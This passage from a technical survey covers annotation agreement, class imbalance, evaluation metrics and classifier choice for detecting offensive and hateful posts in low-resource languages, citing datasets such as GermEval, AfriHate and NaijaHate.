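κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

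Cohen's kappa estimates the agreement expected by chance, Pe, from how often each annotator uses each label. Here the chance that both mark a post as offensive is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both mark it as harmless is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Pe is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators by pooling their labels, and gives the same result in this example.

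Free-marginal kappa, also called Randolph's kappa, treats all classes as equally likely, so Pe is 1/k for k classes. With two classes, Pe is 0.50, and the same 100 pairs of labels give a kappa of 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. De is the disagreement expected if all 200 labels were randomly reassigned, which is 2 × 20 × 180/(200 × 199), or 0.181. Alpha is therefore 0.45. Alpha can be calculated for any number of annotators, even if some skipped some posts.

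The same judgements can thus score 0.44 on Cohen's kappa or 0.80 on free-marginal kappa. Cohen's kappa is low because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked as offensive. Free-marginal kappa is higher because it gives more credit for agreement on the 85 harmless posts. Agreement on the 15 matters more for a project that aims to find offensive posts.

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas can be low when a class is very rare, even if annotators agree on nearly every post. When annotators marked scams in the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected, their raw agreement exceeded 97%, but Fleiss' kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages. *AfriHate* uses free-marginal kappa because it suits tasks with multiple annotators, but Fleiss' kappa and alpha do too, so this reason does not favour it over them. Publishing the raw counts for each class would let readers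 calculate whichever measure they need.

### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

Two more projects report the lowest and highest agreement. *CoRoSeOf* (Hoefels, Çöltekin and Mădroane, 2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 for Romanian tweets labelled for sexist and offensive language. *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* (Anusha, Vikram and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.984 for YouTube comments in Tulu, a language of southern India. The table lists their figures with those of the other projects.

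| Posts | Agreement | Measure | Classes | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tweets, 2018 | 0.66 | Kappa, type not stated | Other, profanity, insult, abuse | Three labels on 240 tweets; one label on the rest |
| Tweets in 15 African languages | 0.46 to 0.81 | Free-marginal kappa | Hate, abusive, neutral | Three or four labels on every tweet |
| Tigrinya comments | 0.758 | Cohen's kappa | Abusive or not | Two labels on 900 comments; one on most others |
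| Romanian tweets | 0.45 | Fleiss' kappa | Sexist and offensive labels | Several annotators for 39,245 tweets |
| Tulu comments | 0.984 | Krippendorff's alpha | Two offensive classes, not offensive, not Tulu | Three labels each; comments with three different labels discarded |
| Bengali tweets | 0.696 | Krippendorff's alpha | Hateful, offensive, normal | Two labels each, plus an expert for disagreements |
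| Kiswahili posts | 0.72 | Free-marginal kappa | Hate, offensive, neutral | Three annotators for 6,451 posts |

The choice of measure alone can change the order of the languages, so these scores don't establish that the Tulu labels are the best and the Romanian ones the worst. In *AfriHate*, for example, Twi has a free-marginal kappa of 0.75 and Tigrinya 0.46. With three classes, these correspond to raw agreement of 83% and 64%. But 84% of the final Twi labels are "abusive", so annotators would often agree on that label by chance. If individual annotators used the classes in about the same proportions as the final labels, Fleiss' kappa would be roughly 0.40 for Twi and 0.37 for Tigrinya, and almost the whole gap would disappear. Kinyarwanda, whose labels are more evenly spread, would stay at about 0.80.

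Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to label. Gaim and colleagues had the same nine people label the same 900 Tigrinya comments for abusiveness, sentiment and topic. Cohen's kappa was 0.758 for the two abusiveness classes, 0.649 for four kinds of sentiment and 0.603 for five topics. The team checked 25 disagreements about topic and found that most of the comments fitted more than one topic. Annotators had to choose between defensible answers, so the lower agreement does not mean they were less careful about topics.

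Some teams also calculate agreement after removing difficult posts. Wiegand and colleagues' 0.66 covers only the 240 shared tweets left after exclusions, so it omits any disagreement over which tweets to exclude. Selecting posts in advance can also raise agreement. *AfriHate* suggests that agreement was high in Kinyarwanda and Twi because native speakers had hand-picked tweets that were likely to be hateful or abusive.

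Agreement on the Tulu comments is more likely to be high because the instructions told annotators to rely on explicit offensive cues than because the team discarded difficult comments. The class for comments in other languages is also easy to recognise. Discarding comments cannot explain most of the figure, since the team kept 3,845 of about 4,000. Even if all 155 missing comments had received three different labels, putting them back would probably leave alpha slightly above 0.9. Anusha and colleagues list comments that are hard to interpret, such as one calling the acting in a comedy scene "a bomb", which could be praise or mockery. Near-perfect agreement on explicit cues does not show that annotators can tell praise from mockery in such comments.

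Agreement can vary widely within one language, so a low figure is not a property of the language itself. Onuoha and colleagues found agreement between 0.13 and 0.55 in three Swahili datasets, whereas Lisalitsa reports 0.72. Training can raise agreement within a single project. In one of the three datasets, a collection of political posts compiled by Onyango and colleagues, kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds. Agreement also differs between languages when the labelling scheme is the same. Tonneau and colleagues used one scheme for random tweets in all their languages and got Fleiss' kappas from 0.36 to 0.65.

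### Who disagrees, and about what?

For *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language* (Boucherit and Abainia, 2022), five native speakers labeled 10,258 Facebook comments. "Abusive" means swearwords or sexual content, and "offensive" covers hate, aggression and attacks on a target. In the first round, two annotators split the comments between them, and in the second, the other three did the same. In the third, the first two swapped shares and resolved conflicting labels.

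The team discarded 1,509 comments that were unclear, hard to label or entirely in another language, which left 8,749 final labels. Labels from the first two rounds matched for about 83% of the comments finally labelled abusive but only 73% of those finally labelled offensive, as a swearword is easier to recognise than an attack without one.

The three second-round annotators also seem to have been more lenient than the first-round pair. They recognised 82% of the comments finally labelled offensive and 96% of those finally labelled normal, compared with 91% and 87% for the pair. The stricter pair then settled all the conflicts, which an outside expert would have done more fairly.

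Boucherit and Abainia name gender, age, culture and insufficient training as causes of disagreement. They also suggest that some annotators may be so used to offensive comments that they consider them normal. This is plausible, but part of their evidence is a set of labels that matched only 27.5% of the final offensive labels. That set appears to come from the third round, which covered only disputed comments and so could not include most of the offensive ones. The paper gives no ages, genders or backgrounds for the five annotators, so nobody can test the other explanations.

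*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, did collect such information, from 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness and then completed a questionnaire about moral values. Each of the 4,554 comments was rated by at least three people in each region.

Regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups, such as Muslims, Christians or transgender people. The standard deviation of the regional majority votes averaged 0.47 for these comments, and an even split of four regions against four would give roughly 0.5. The average was 0.41 for a general selection, even though the team had weighted it towards contentious comments. Attacks on groups are therefore likely to be among the hardest posts to label consistently, and the abuse and hate classes depend on them.

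These figures exaggerate how much regions differ, because a majority vote among three people can easily change if one of them is replaced. Region makes a difference, but agreement was very low even among people from the same region, at 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. Grouping people by moral values did not consistently raise agreement. One of the six groups reached 0.18, while another, whose members agreed least with the questionnaire's moral statements, had only 0.07.

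Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. On average, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, even though the comments were in English. Perhaps people who know a language well are more willing to admit confusion, while others guess. Women and people over 50 also chose this answer more often. Projects that discard such answers, as Davani's team did for its main analysis, lose more judgements from some groups than others.

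The study has limits for low-resource languages. All participants had to read English well, and the team did not analyse divisions specific to one region, such as caste. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's readiness to call posts offensive does not mean platforms should have different rules for that group.

### Enforce one definition or keep every view?

If annotators disagree, a team can improve its instructions until the annotators agree, or treat the disagreement as information. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. It argues that a team has to choose one deliberately, because otherwise its dataset will neither record people's beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently.

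They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

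Annotators given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions. This matters for projects like that of Aliyu and colleagues, whose published guideline defines each of its three classes in one sentence. Their retraining may well have increased agreement among annotators, but other researchers cannot read what the trainers said.

Detailed instructions suit moderation because users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to all of them. They also make disagreement useful for quality control, since it means an annotator made a mistake or the instructions have a gap. Critics can also read the rule and object to it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends prescriptive guidelines for building a moderation system.

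Deciding whose definition to enforce is difficult. Annotators may agree closely only because they have all learned to apply the majority's prejudices. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend annotators with varied backgrounds even for prescriptive work, and warn that instructions cannot cover every post or eliminate personal bias.

Recording each annotator's judgement can reveal differences that a single definition obscures. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which people with lived experience of a topic judged posts differently from graduate students without it. An insider may recognise a threat that outsiders miss, or read a reclaimed slur as friendly. If two students outvote the insider, the final label does not reflect the insider's judgement.

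Research that preserves differences between annotators' labels is called perspectivism, and it has a weak and a strong form. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) defines the weak form as collecting and analysing individual labels, and the strong form as also using them to train and evaluate models. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) takes a strong position, treating every annotation as a valid expression of someone's perspective rather than an error.

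Only some disagreement between annotators seems to reflect different perspectives. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework* points out that it can also come from careless work, ambiguous posts or missing information. A team could separate some mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, from opinions by asking annotators to label a few posts again a week later, though this means reading more abuse.

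*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) criticizes existing perspectivist work for mostly reducing differences in opinion to a single demographic or social dimension. The low agreement within regions in D3CODE supports this criticism. A model that predicted "the African view" of a comment would misrepresent many of the Africans in the study.

Descriptive annotation also needs many annotators if the aim is to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate dozens or even hundreds per post, and mention a study in which 641 annotators covered only 15 posts. Three Tulu speakers cannot represent everyone who speaks Tulu. Small teams that want to train a moderation tool are therefore better off with detailed instructions, provided that people from the groups under attack help to write them. They can still publish every annotator's labels, as *AfriHate* does, so that others can study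 the disagreements.

### Can language models do the labelling?

Language models can label thousands of posts cheaply, and reading abuse does not tire or distress them. But *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments and found serious problems. Three graduate students had sorted the comments into five harmful classes and "not hateful". The researchers told each model to answer as an annotator with a particular identity, such as female or Muslim, then changed the identity to see whether the label changed.

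GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45% of its labels when its stated identity switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". Qwen 2.5, a small 7-billion-parameter model, changed only 0.86% between "female" and "not female", but it was still inaccurate, with an F1 of about 0.41 for the female identity. Many models also changed their labels when the prompt was reworded. The models' explanations closely resembled those written by people even when the labels were wrong, so a plausible explanation is not a reason to trust a label.

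None of the models met the researchers' standard for a "human-like" annotator, which included an F1 and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.85. That standard is demanding, since only the Tulu project in the earlier table reports agreement that high between people. The classes also overlap, and in a test with smaller models, removing "offensive" from the list improved results more than removing any other class. A change of label is not always a fault, because if women and men really judge a comment differently, a model asked to imitate each should sometimes give different labels.

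Models and people can be compared more directly in Tigrinya, because both labelled the same 900 comments. Half of the comments are abusive, so GPT-4o's accuracy without examples corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy with a few examples corresponds to 0.59. Pairs of human annotators reached 0.758. The comparison slightly favours people, because their labels helped to determine the final ones, but the gap is large. Without examples, LLaMA-3.2 3B, a small open model, labelled 96.9% of the comments abusive, which makes it useless as an annotator.

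Agreement was higher in *IndicSafe* (2026), which compares GPT-4o with human annotators in 12 South Asian languages. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, and was 0.66 for offensive language and hate speech. But the material was for testing the safety of language models, and may be easier to classify than comments full of slang.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that for German, a well-resourced language, classifiers trained on one model's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels.

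A team working on a low-resource language can give a current model the pilot test it gives new annotators, and compare the model's labels with those of native speakers for each class. A majority vote over three runs of the model can't replace this test, because the model may repeat the same misunderstanding each time. If the model passes, it can label most of the training data. Native speakers should still label the test set, without seeing the model's labels first.

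## What does class imbalance do to training and to scores?

In the GermEval 2018 test set, 2,330 of the 3,532 tweets are labelled "other". A program that answers "other" every time has an accuracy of 66%. Its F1 is 79.5 for "other" and 0 for each offensive class, so its macro-F1 is 19.9. This is why Wiegand and colleagues ranked the competing classifiers by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The table gives the class sizes and the F1 scores of the two best four-class runs.

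| Class | Training tweets | Test tweets | F1, winner | F1, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 3,321 | 2,330 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Abuse | 1,022 | 773 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Insult | 595 | 381 | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| Profanity | 71 | 48 | 29.6 | 20.3 |

### How 48 tweets decided the ranking

The runner-up labelled 2,632 tweets correctly, 30 more than the winner, for an accuracy of 74.5% against 73.7%. It was also better at recognising insults. The average F1 of the three classes other than profanity was 60.6 for the runner-up and 59.2 for the winner.

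Both runs correctly labelled 12 of the 48 profane tweets. The winner labelled 33 tweets as profanity and the runner-up labelled 70, so the winner had 21 false positives and the runner-up had 58. Those 37 extra errors put the runner-up in second place, even though profane tweets make up only 1.4% of the test set.

Macro-F1 is designed to weight every class equally, which is reasonable if a platform cares as much about profanity as about abuse. But 48 profanity tweets are too few to measure performance on that class precisely. Finding 12 of them gives a recall of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 39%. One more correct profanity label would have raised the winner's macro-F1 by half a point.

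Wiegand and colleagues acknowledge that the profanity class lowered the scores. The best macro-F1 fell from 76.8 on the binary task (offensive or not) to 52.7 on the four-class task, while the best accuracy fell by only about five points.

### Two formulas with one name

The winner's official macro-F1 is 52.71, yet the mean of its four F1 scores is 51.80. The difference comes from the formula. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two versions in the literature. For n classes with precision Pᵢ and recall Rᵢ, they are:

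Averaged F1 = (1/n) × Σ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

F1 of averages = 2 × mean P × mean R / (mean P + mean R)

GermEval used the F1 of averages, which is the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall. The winner's mean precision was 56.85 and its mean recall was 49.13, so its F1 was 52.71.

F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and it can greatly overstate performance. In an example by Opitz and Burst, a classifier has an F1 of 0.02 on both of its classes. One class has nearly perfect recall and very low precision, and the other has the reverse. Mean precision and mean recall across the two classes are therefore both about 0.5, and so is the F1 calculated from them, while averaged F1 is 0.02.

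A milder version of this happened in GermEval. The run in fourth place labelled only three tweets as profanity and got one right. Its recall for profanity was 2%, but its precision of 33% was among the highest for that class and raised the run's mean precision. Under averaged F1, the run's score falls from 43.0 to 38.5, and the run drops to eighth of the ten in the published table.

Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, which is also more useful for rare classes because good scores on one class cannot mask a failure on another. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes one advantage of F1 of averages: with n classes, random guessing scores 1/n however uneven the classes are. Papers should state which formula they use, since a one-point difference between two systems may be smaller than the difference between the formulas.

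### Why training neglects rare classes

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its average loss over all the training posts. In GermEval, only 71 of the 5,009 training tweets are labeled profanity. Suppose an adjustment raises the loss on each of these by 1.0 and lowers it on each "other" tweet by 0.03. The profane tweets add 71 to the total loss, but the "other" tweets subtract about 100, so the average falls even though the classifier does worse on profanity.

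Programs usually make these adjustments after each small batch of posts. With 16 tweets per batch, the size Gaim and colleagues used for Tigrinya, about four out of five batches of the German data would contain no profanity.

Even a classifier that estimates probabilities perfectly will seldom choose a rare class. There are 47 times as many "other" tweets as profane ones, so even if an expression is 20 times as common in profane tweets as in "other" ones, a tweet containing it is still more likely to be "other" than profane. Labeling all such tweets "other" maximizes accuracy but misses the profane ones.

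Imbalance can make a class disappear from a model's predictions. *Bangla Hate Speech Classification with Fine-tuned Transformer Models* (2025) reports an experiment that did not correct for imbalance. BanglaBERT, an encoder for Bangla, had the best overall result but did not correctly identify any profane or abusive posts. Two multilingual models also failed to identify any abusive posts. The main score was micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every post has one label, so these failures barely lowered it.

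Macro-F1 reveals poor performance on rare labels. *BOISHOMMO* (Azam, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a best macro-F1 of 0.21 on 2,499 Bangla comments with ten overlapping labels. Scores differed widely between common labels, such as behaviour, and rare ones, such as disability. The paper tested only two simple models, so a pretrained encoder might do better.

Class imbalance is a separate problem from having too few examples. Seventy-one tweets contain only a fraction of the ways German speakers swear. Most remedies for imbalance change how much those tweets count, which cannot teach the classifier a swearword that none of them contains.

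### Class weights

The commonest remedy multiplies the loss on each post by a weight for its class. For N training posts, K classes and n posts in class c, the usual formula is:

w = N / (K × n)

In GermEval, weighting classes by inverse frequency gives weights of 5,009/(4 × 3,321) = 0.38 for "other", 1.23 for abuse, 2.10 for insult and 17.64 for profanity. A mistake on a profane tweet then counts about 47 times as much as one on an "other" tweet, and each class has a quarter of the total weight.

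Most low-resource datasets need less drastic weights. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) applies the formula to 72,771 posts in Urdu written in Latin letters, of which 13,097 are toxic. The weights are 2.78 for toxic posts and 0.61 for the rest. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.82 and 0.18 without changing their ratio.

High weights also magnify errors in the labels. Most of the German tweets had only one annotator, and a single mistaken profanity label would have as much influence as 47 mistaken "other" labels. Weighting makes the classifier behave as if a quarter of all tweets were profane, so it raises more false alarms. If only 1% of the harmless test tweets were misclassified as profanity, there would be 23 false alarms, more than the winning run had in total.

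Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, tested class weights on English posts labelled for polarisation, meaning hostility between groups. Without the weights, macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.72, even though the larger class was only 1.78 times the size of the smaller. Oguntade attributes the drop to the unweighted models collapsing into predicting the majority class. The collapse can't have been complete, because always predicting the majority class would give a macro-F1 of about 0.39. All runs used the same random seed, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

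### Focal loss

Class weights treat all posts in a class alike. Focal loss also reduces the influence of posts that the classifier already gets right. If p is the probability it assigns to the correct class, and α is a class weight, the loss is:

L = −α × (1 − p)^γ × log p

Focal loss with γ = 2, a common setting, keeps only 1% of the ordinary loss for a post when the model gives its labelled class a probability of 0.9, and 81% when that probability is 0.1. This raises the second post's loss from about 22 times the first's to about 1,770 times. Thousands of easy "other" tweets therefore no longer outweigh a few difficult profane ones. But a post can also be difficult because an annotator mislabelled it, and focal loss increases the share of the total loss that comes from those posts too.

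The evidence does not favour focal loss over plain class weights. In preliminary experiments, *MUTEX* (2026), a system that marks the toxic words in Urdu posts, reached an F1 of 60.0 with class weights and 59.4 with focal loss. That gap is too small to prove weights are better, but they are simpler, and the developers kept them.

A more systematic test exists only for English. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) compared plain loss, class weights and focal loss on the three levels of OLID, running each combination three times. They found that choosing a loss by how severe the imbalance looks gave worse and less stable results than choosing by experiment. A team with a new dataset should therefore try all three losses, which takes no extra annotation.

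### Copies, paraphrases and synthetic posts

Oversampling repeats posts from the rare classes until the classes are equal in size. A GermEval team would use each profane tweet about 47 times, and the training set would grow from 5,009 tweets to 13,284. On average this has the same effect on the loss as class weights, but profanity appears in nearly every batch. The classifier may memorise the copies. Undersampling removes posts from the larger classes, which would leave 71 tweets per class and discard 94% of the German data.

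*ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for Nepali memes trained with hateful examples oversampled to match the number of safe ones. The copied images were randomly altered to discourage memorisation. Text is harder to alter without changing the correct label. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) lists synonym replacement and random insertion, swapping and deletion of words as augmentation methods. Deleting "Damn" from "Damn, what a beautiful goal that was!" would change the correct label from profanity to "other", but the copy would keep its old label.

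*How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context* (2025) used paraphrasing software to add examples to two rare classes of Bengali posts about communal violence. The classes were still uneven in size, and models trained on the enlarged data did better with class weights than without them.

Language models can also label posts from the web to provide more training data. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), this raised F1 by 10.6 points for a one-billion-parameter model but by only 0.6 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Presumably the larger model had already learned most of what the new labels could add. Ordinary web text is mostly harmless, so the datasets labelled this way were also severely imbalanced, especially in low-resource languages.

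Copies and paraphrases of training posts must stay out of the test and validation sets, like the training posts themselves. *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), which describes a system for detecting polarisation in many languages, split its data before adding any synthetic posts. In such data, the harmful class is sometimes the more common one. Polarised posts outnumbered the others ten to one in Khmer, while in Hausa the others outnumbered polarised posts eight to one.

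### Two stages or fewer classes

A two-stage classifier first separates offensive posts from the rest, then sorts only the offensive ones into classes. In GermEval, profanity would make up 4.2% of the second stage's training data, instead of 1.4% of the full training set. The largest class would be 14 times the size of the profanity class instead of 47 times, but profanity would still have only 71 examples.

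In a two-stage classifier, the second stage cannot recover a post that the first has discarded. If the first stage finds 65% of profane tweets and the second correctly labels 40% of those, overall recall is 26%. Ren and colleagues traced about a fifth of the errors in their three-stage English system to the first stage. Even so, the system beat a single model that learned all three levels together by 7.1 points of macro-F1 on the most imbalanced level. It needed three times as many parameters as the single model and took 1.67 times as long to process a post.

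Merging profanity with insult, or all offensive classes into one, removes the rare class. The score rises, but partly because the task is now easier. Merging is still the most honest choice if a dataset has only a few dozen examples of the rare class and nobody can label more, provided that the published dataset keeps the original labels.

### Moving the threshold

When a classifier scores each label separately, few posts may reach the usual threshold of 0.5 for a rare label. Lowering the threshold doesn't require retraining and finds more posts with that label, but it also produces more false alarms.

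Oguntade used a program to tune the thresholds for five labels, each a kind of target in polarised posts, such as political or religious groups. The program first tried one threshold for all labels, from 0.20 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, and kept the best. It then adjusted each label's threshold by up to 0.15 in either direction, in steps of 0.01. On Swahili validation data, the macro-F1 of AfriBERTa, an encoder for African languages, rose from 0.13 to 0.56. An English model improved from 0.25 to 0.46.

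These gains are probably inflated. The paper's text and table disagree about some of them, and the program chose the thresholds on the same validation data that produced the scores. On the official test sets for this task, Oguntade scored 0.50 for Swahili and 0.34 for English. Oguntade attributes the drop to differences between the datasets, but fitting the thresholds too closely to the few examples of rare categories could have the same effect. The English training data had only 72 posts in the rarest category, gender and sexuality, so a 20% validation set would contain about 14 of them.

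Thresholds and class weights are the cheapest remedies to test, so they are a sensible starting point.

### The Yorùbá case

Only 150 of the 4,879 Yorùbá tweets in *AfriHate* (3.1%) are labelled as hate, which was too few for ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder pretrained on 76 African languages, with GPT-4o.

| Method | F1, hate | F1, abusive | F1, neutral | Macro-F1 |
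|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Yorùbá alone | 6.9 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuned on all 15 languages | 11.8 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o with 20 examples | 53.0 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 71.5 |

GPT-4o was slightly worse on the two common classes, and its whole advantage came from the hate class. In the published version of this table, one of the Swahili rows mistakenly repeats the results for Igbo, but the Yorùbá figures match the gains stated in the text.

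The fine-tuned model trained on even fewer examples than the total. *AfriHate* states that every test set has at least 100 posts of each class, which would leave at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets for training and validation combined. GPT-4o did not depend on those tweets because it had already learned about hate speech, and some Yorùbá, from other text.

Scarcity alone doesn't explain the result, though. The isiZulu data has only 147 hate posts, yet the model fine-tuned on isiZulu alone reached an F1 of 68.8 on hate, about the same as GPT-4o's 67.8. In isiXhosa, with 210 hate posts, fine-tuning reached 66.2, compared with GPT-4o's 38.5. One possible reason is that nearly all the recorded targets in isiZulu are ethnic, so a few words for foreigners may identify many of the posts, whereas Yorùbá hate posts target people by ethnicity, politics, gender and other characteristics. All these class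 scores come from one training run and one prompt, so another run could change them.

*AfriHate* also reports a much higher overall score, 72.4, for the same model fine-tuned on Yorùbá. That score is an average of five runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, because similar gaps appear in Somali and Twi, which also have a rare class. The overall scores look like weighted averages, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, although the paper calls them macro-F1. With 100 hate posts among the 819 test tweets, a weighted average of the three Yorùbá class scores would be about 73.5. The overall score alone doesn't show that the model missed most of the hate posts.

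### From a balanced test to ordinary traffic

A test set can also hide problems by containing too many offensive posts. The best Tigrinya classifier had an accuracy of 86.7% on a test set in which half of the comments were abusive. Suppose it recognises 86.7% of abusive comments (its recall) and 86.7% of harmless ones (its specificity). If the share of abusive comments, or prevalence, is π, then:

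Precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The table applies this to 10,000 comments. In Gaim and colleagues' random control group, 14.3% of comments were abusive. Other researchers found a rate closer to 1% in random Arabic tweets.

| Prevalence | Abusive comments found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,335 | 665 | 87% |
| 14.3% | 1,240 | 1,140 | 52% |
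| 1% | 87 | 1,317 | 6% |

Every row uses the same classifier, with the same accuracy of 86.7%. When 1% of comments are abusive, about 15 of every 16 comments it flags are harmless. For half of the flagged comments to be abusive, it would have to correctly identify 99.1% of harmless comments instead of 86.7%.

The calculation assumes that recall and specificity are the same outside the test set, but they may differ. Gaim's team chose most comments because they contained terms related to abuse, politics or religion, so the harmless comments in the test set are probably harder to recognise than typical harmless comments. But abusive comments without those terms may be easier to miss. Only a test on randomly chosen posts can show which effect is larger.

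### Two tests on random tweets

For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues evaluated models on three sets of Nigerian tweets: some held out from the enriched training data, about 2,000 that the models had scored as most hateful, and 30,000 random ones. They measured average precision, which roughly equals the share of hateful tweets in a set when the tweets are ordered at random.

An encoder pretrained on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets scored 83% on the held-out tweets, 89% on the high-scoring ones and 34% on the random ones. Since only 0.16% of the random tweets are hateful, 34% is about 200 times better than chance. It is still too low for automatic deletion, because no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%.

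Models not trained on this dataset did far worse on the random tweets. Perspective API, a widely used service that rates text for toxicity, scored 4.3%, and GPT-3.5 scored 3.1%. An encoder fine-tuned on American hate speech scored 0.6%, although it had scored 84% on its own held-out data.

The Nigerian classifier would be more useful for choosing which tweets moderators read first. If they read the highest-scoring 1%, they would find 60% of the hateful tweets. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so moderators would read about 9,200 a day, of which roughly 900 would be hateful. Reading the highest-scoring 10% would raise the share found only to 76%.

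In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues extended the comparison by testing public models on random tweets, existing academic datasets and HateCheck (a collection of short sentences written to test particular abilities). Average precision across models was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The next table shows which model did best on the random tweets in each language.

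| Language | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% |

A good score on academic data predicted very little about the score on random tweets. Indonesian had the highest score in the table on academic data but one of the lowest on random tweets, while the French score hardly fell.

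Low prevalence explains only part of the drop. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each language or country were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets share swearwords with hate speech and are several times as common, so a classifier that confuses the two makes many more mistakes in real traffic than on a test set with equal numbers of each. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech to criticise it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the conversation.

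The models also did better where the academic datasets covered the same targets as the hate on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. Political hate, for instance, was common in English tweets but rare in the English datasets. The number of labelled posts had no significant correlation with performance. This is encouraging for low-resource languages, since a small dataset may be more useful than a large one if it covers the right targets. But the analysis covers only 12 languages and countries, and the Kenyan sample contains 31 hateful tweets.

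Moderators would have a harder task with these public models than with the Nigerian one. If they read the top-ranked 1% of tweets, they would find only 20–40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which is 19,300 a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. Platforms also have private models and user reports, which may reduce this work.

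Few teams have the resources to label 30,000 random posts, but measuring precision takes fewer labels. A team can run the finished classifier on a large random collection and label a few hundred of the posts it flags. The share that are offensive is the precision a moderator would see. Recall takes more labelling to measure because the missed posts are scattered among all the posts the classifier did not flag.

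## Which classifiers work best with little labelled data?

In most published tests on low-resource languages, fine-tuned encoders have beaten prompted language models, usually after training on 2,000 to 15,000 labelled posts. Prompting has tended to do better when there are only a few dozen labelled posts, either in total or in the class of interest. Most of the prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

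### Word lists and older classifiers

The simplest classifier flags every post that contains a word from a list of offensive words. It needs no training, and anyone can see why it flagged a post. But it flags harmless swearing and misses insults made of ordinary words. In the random Nigerian sample described earlier, only three of the 49 hateful tweets contained a word from the researchers' list.

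Older machine-learning classifiers record which words each labelled post contains, then use a method such as a support vector machine (SVM) to find the word weights that best separate offensive posts from the rest. They treat "donkey" and "goat" as unrelated words, so "useless donkey" in the training data provides no information about "goat".

Gaikwad and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same 1,874 tweets in Marathi, an Indian language with over 80 million speakers:

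| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.75 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) on words | 0.77 |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.84 |
| Multilingual BERT, an encoder from 2018 | 0.89 |
| XLM-R, large version | 0.91 |

Word-based classifiers are still a useful check on encoders. If one scores nearly as well as an encoder, the dataset's offensive posts probably share a few telltale words, and the encoder's high score is weak evidence that it can recognise offensive posts without them. The Marathi scores may overstate how well the classifiers work, because the team found its offensive tweets by searching for 22 common curse words.

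### An encoder pretrained on the language

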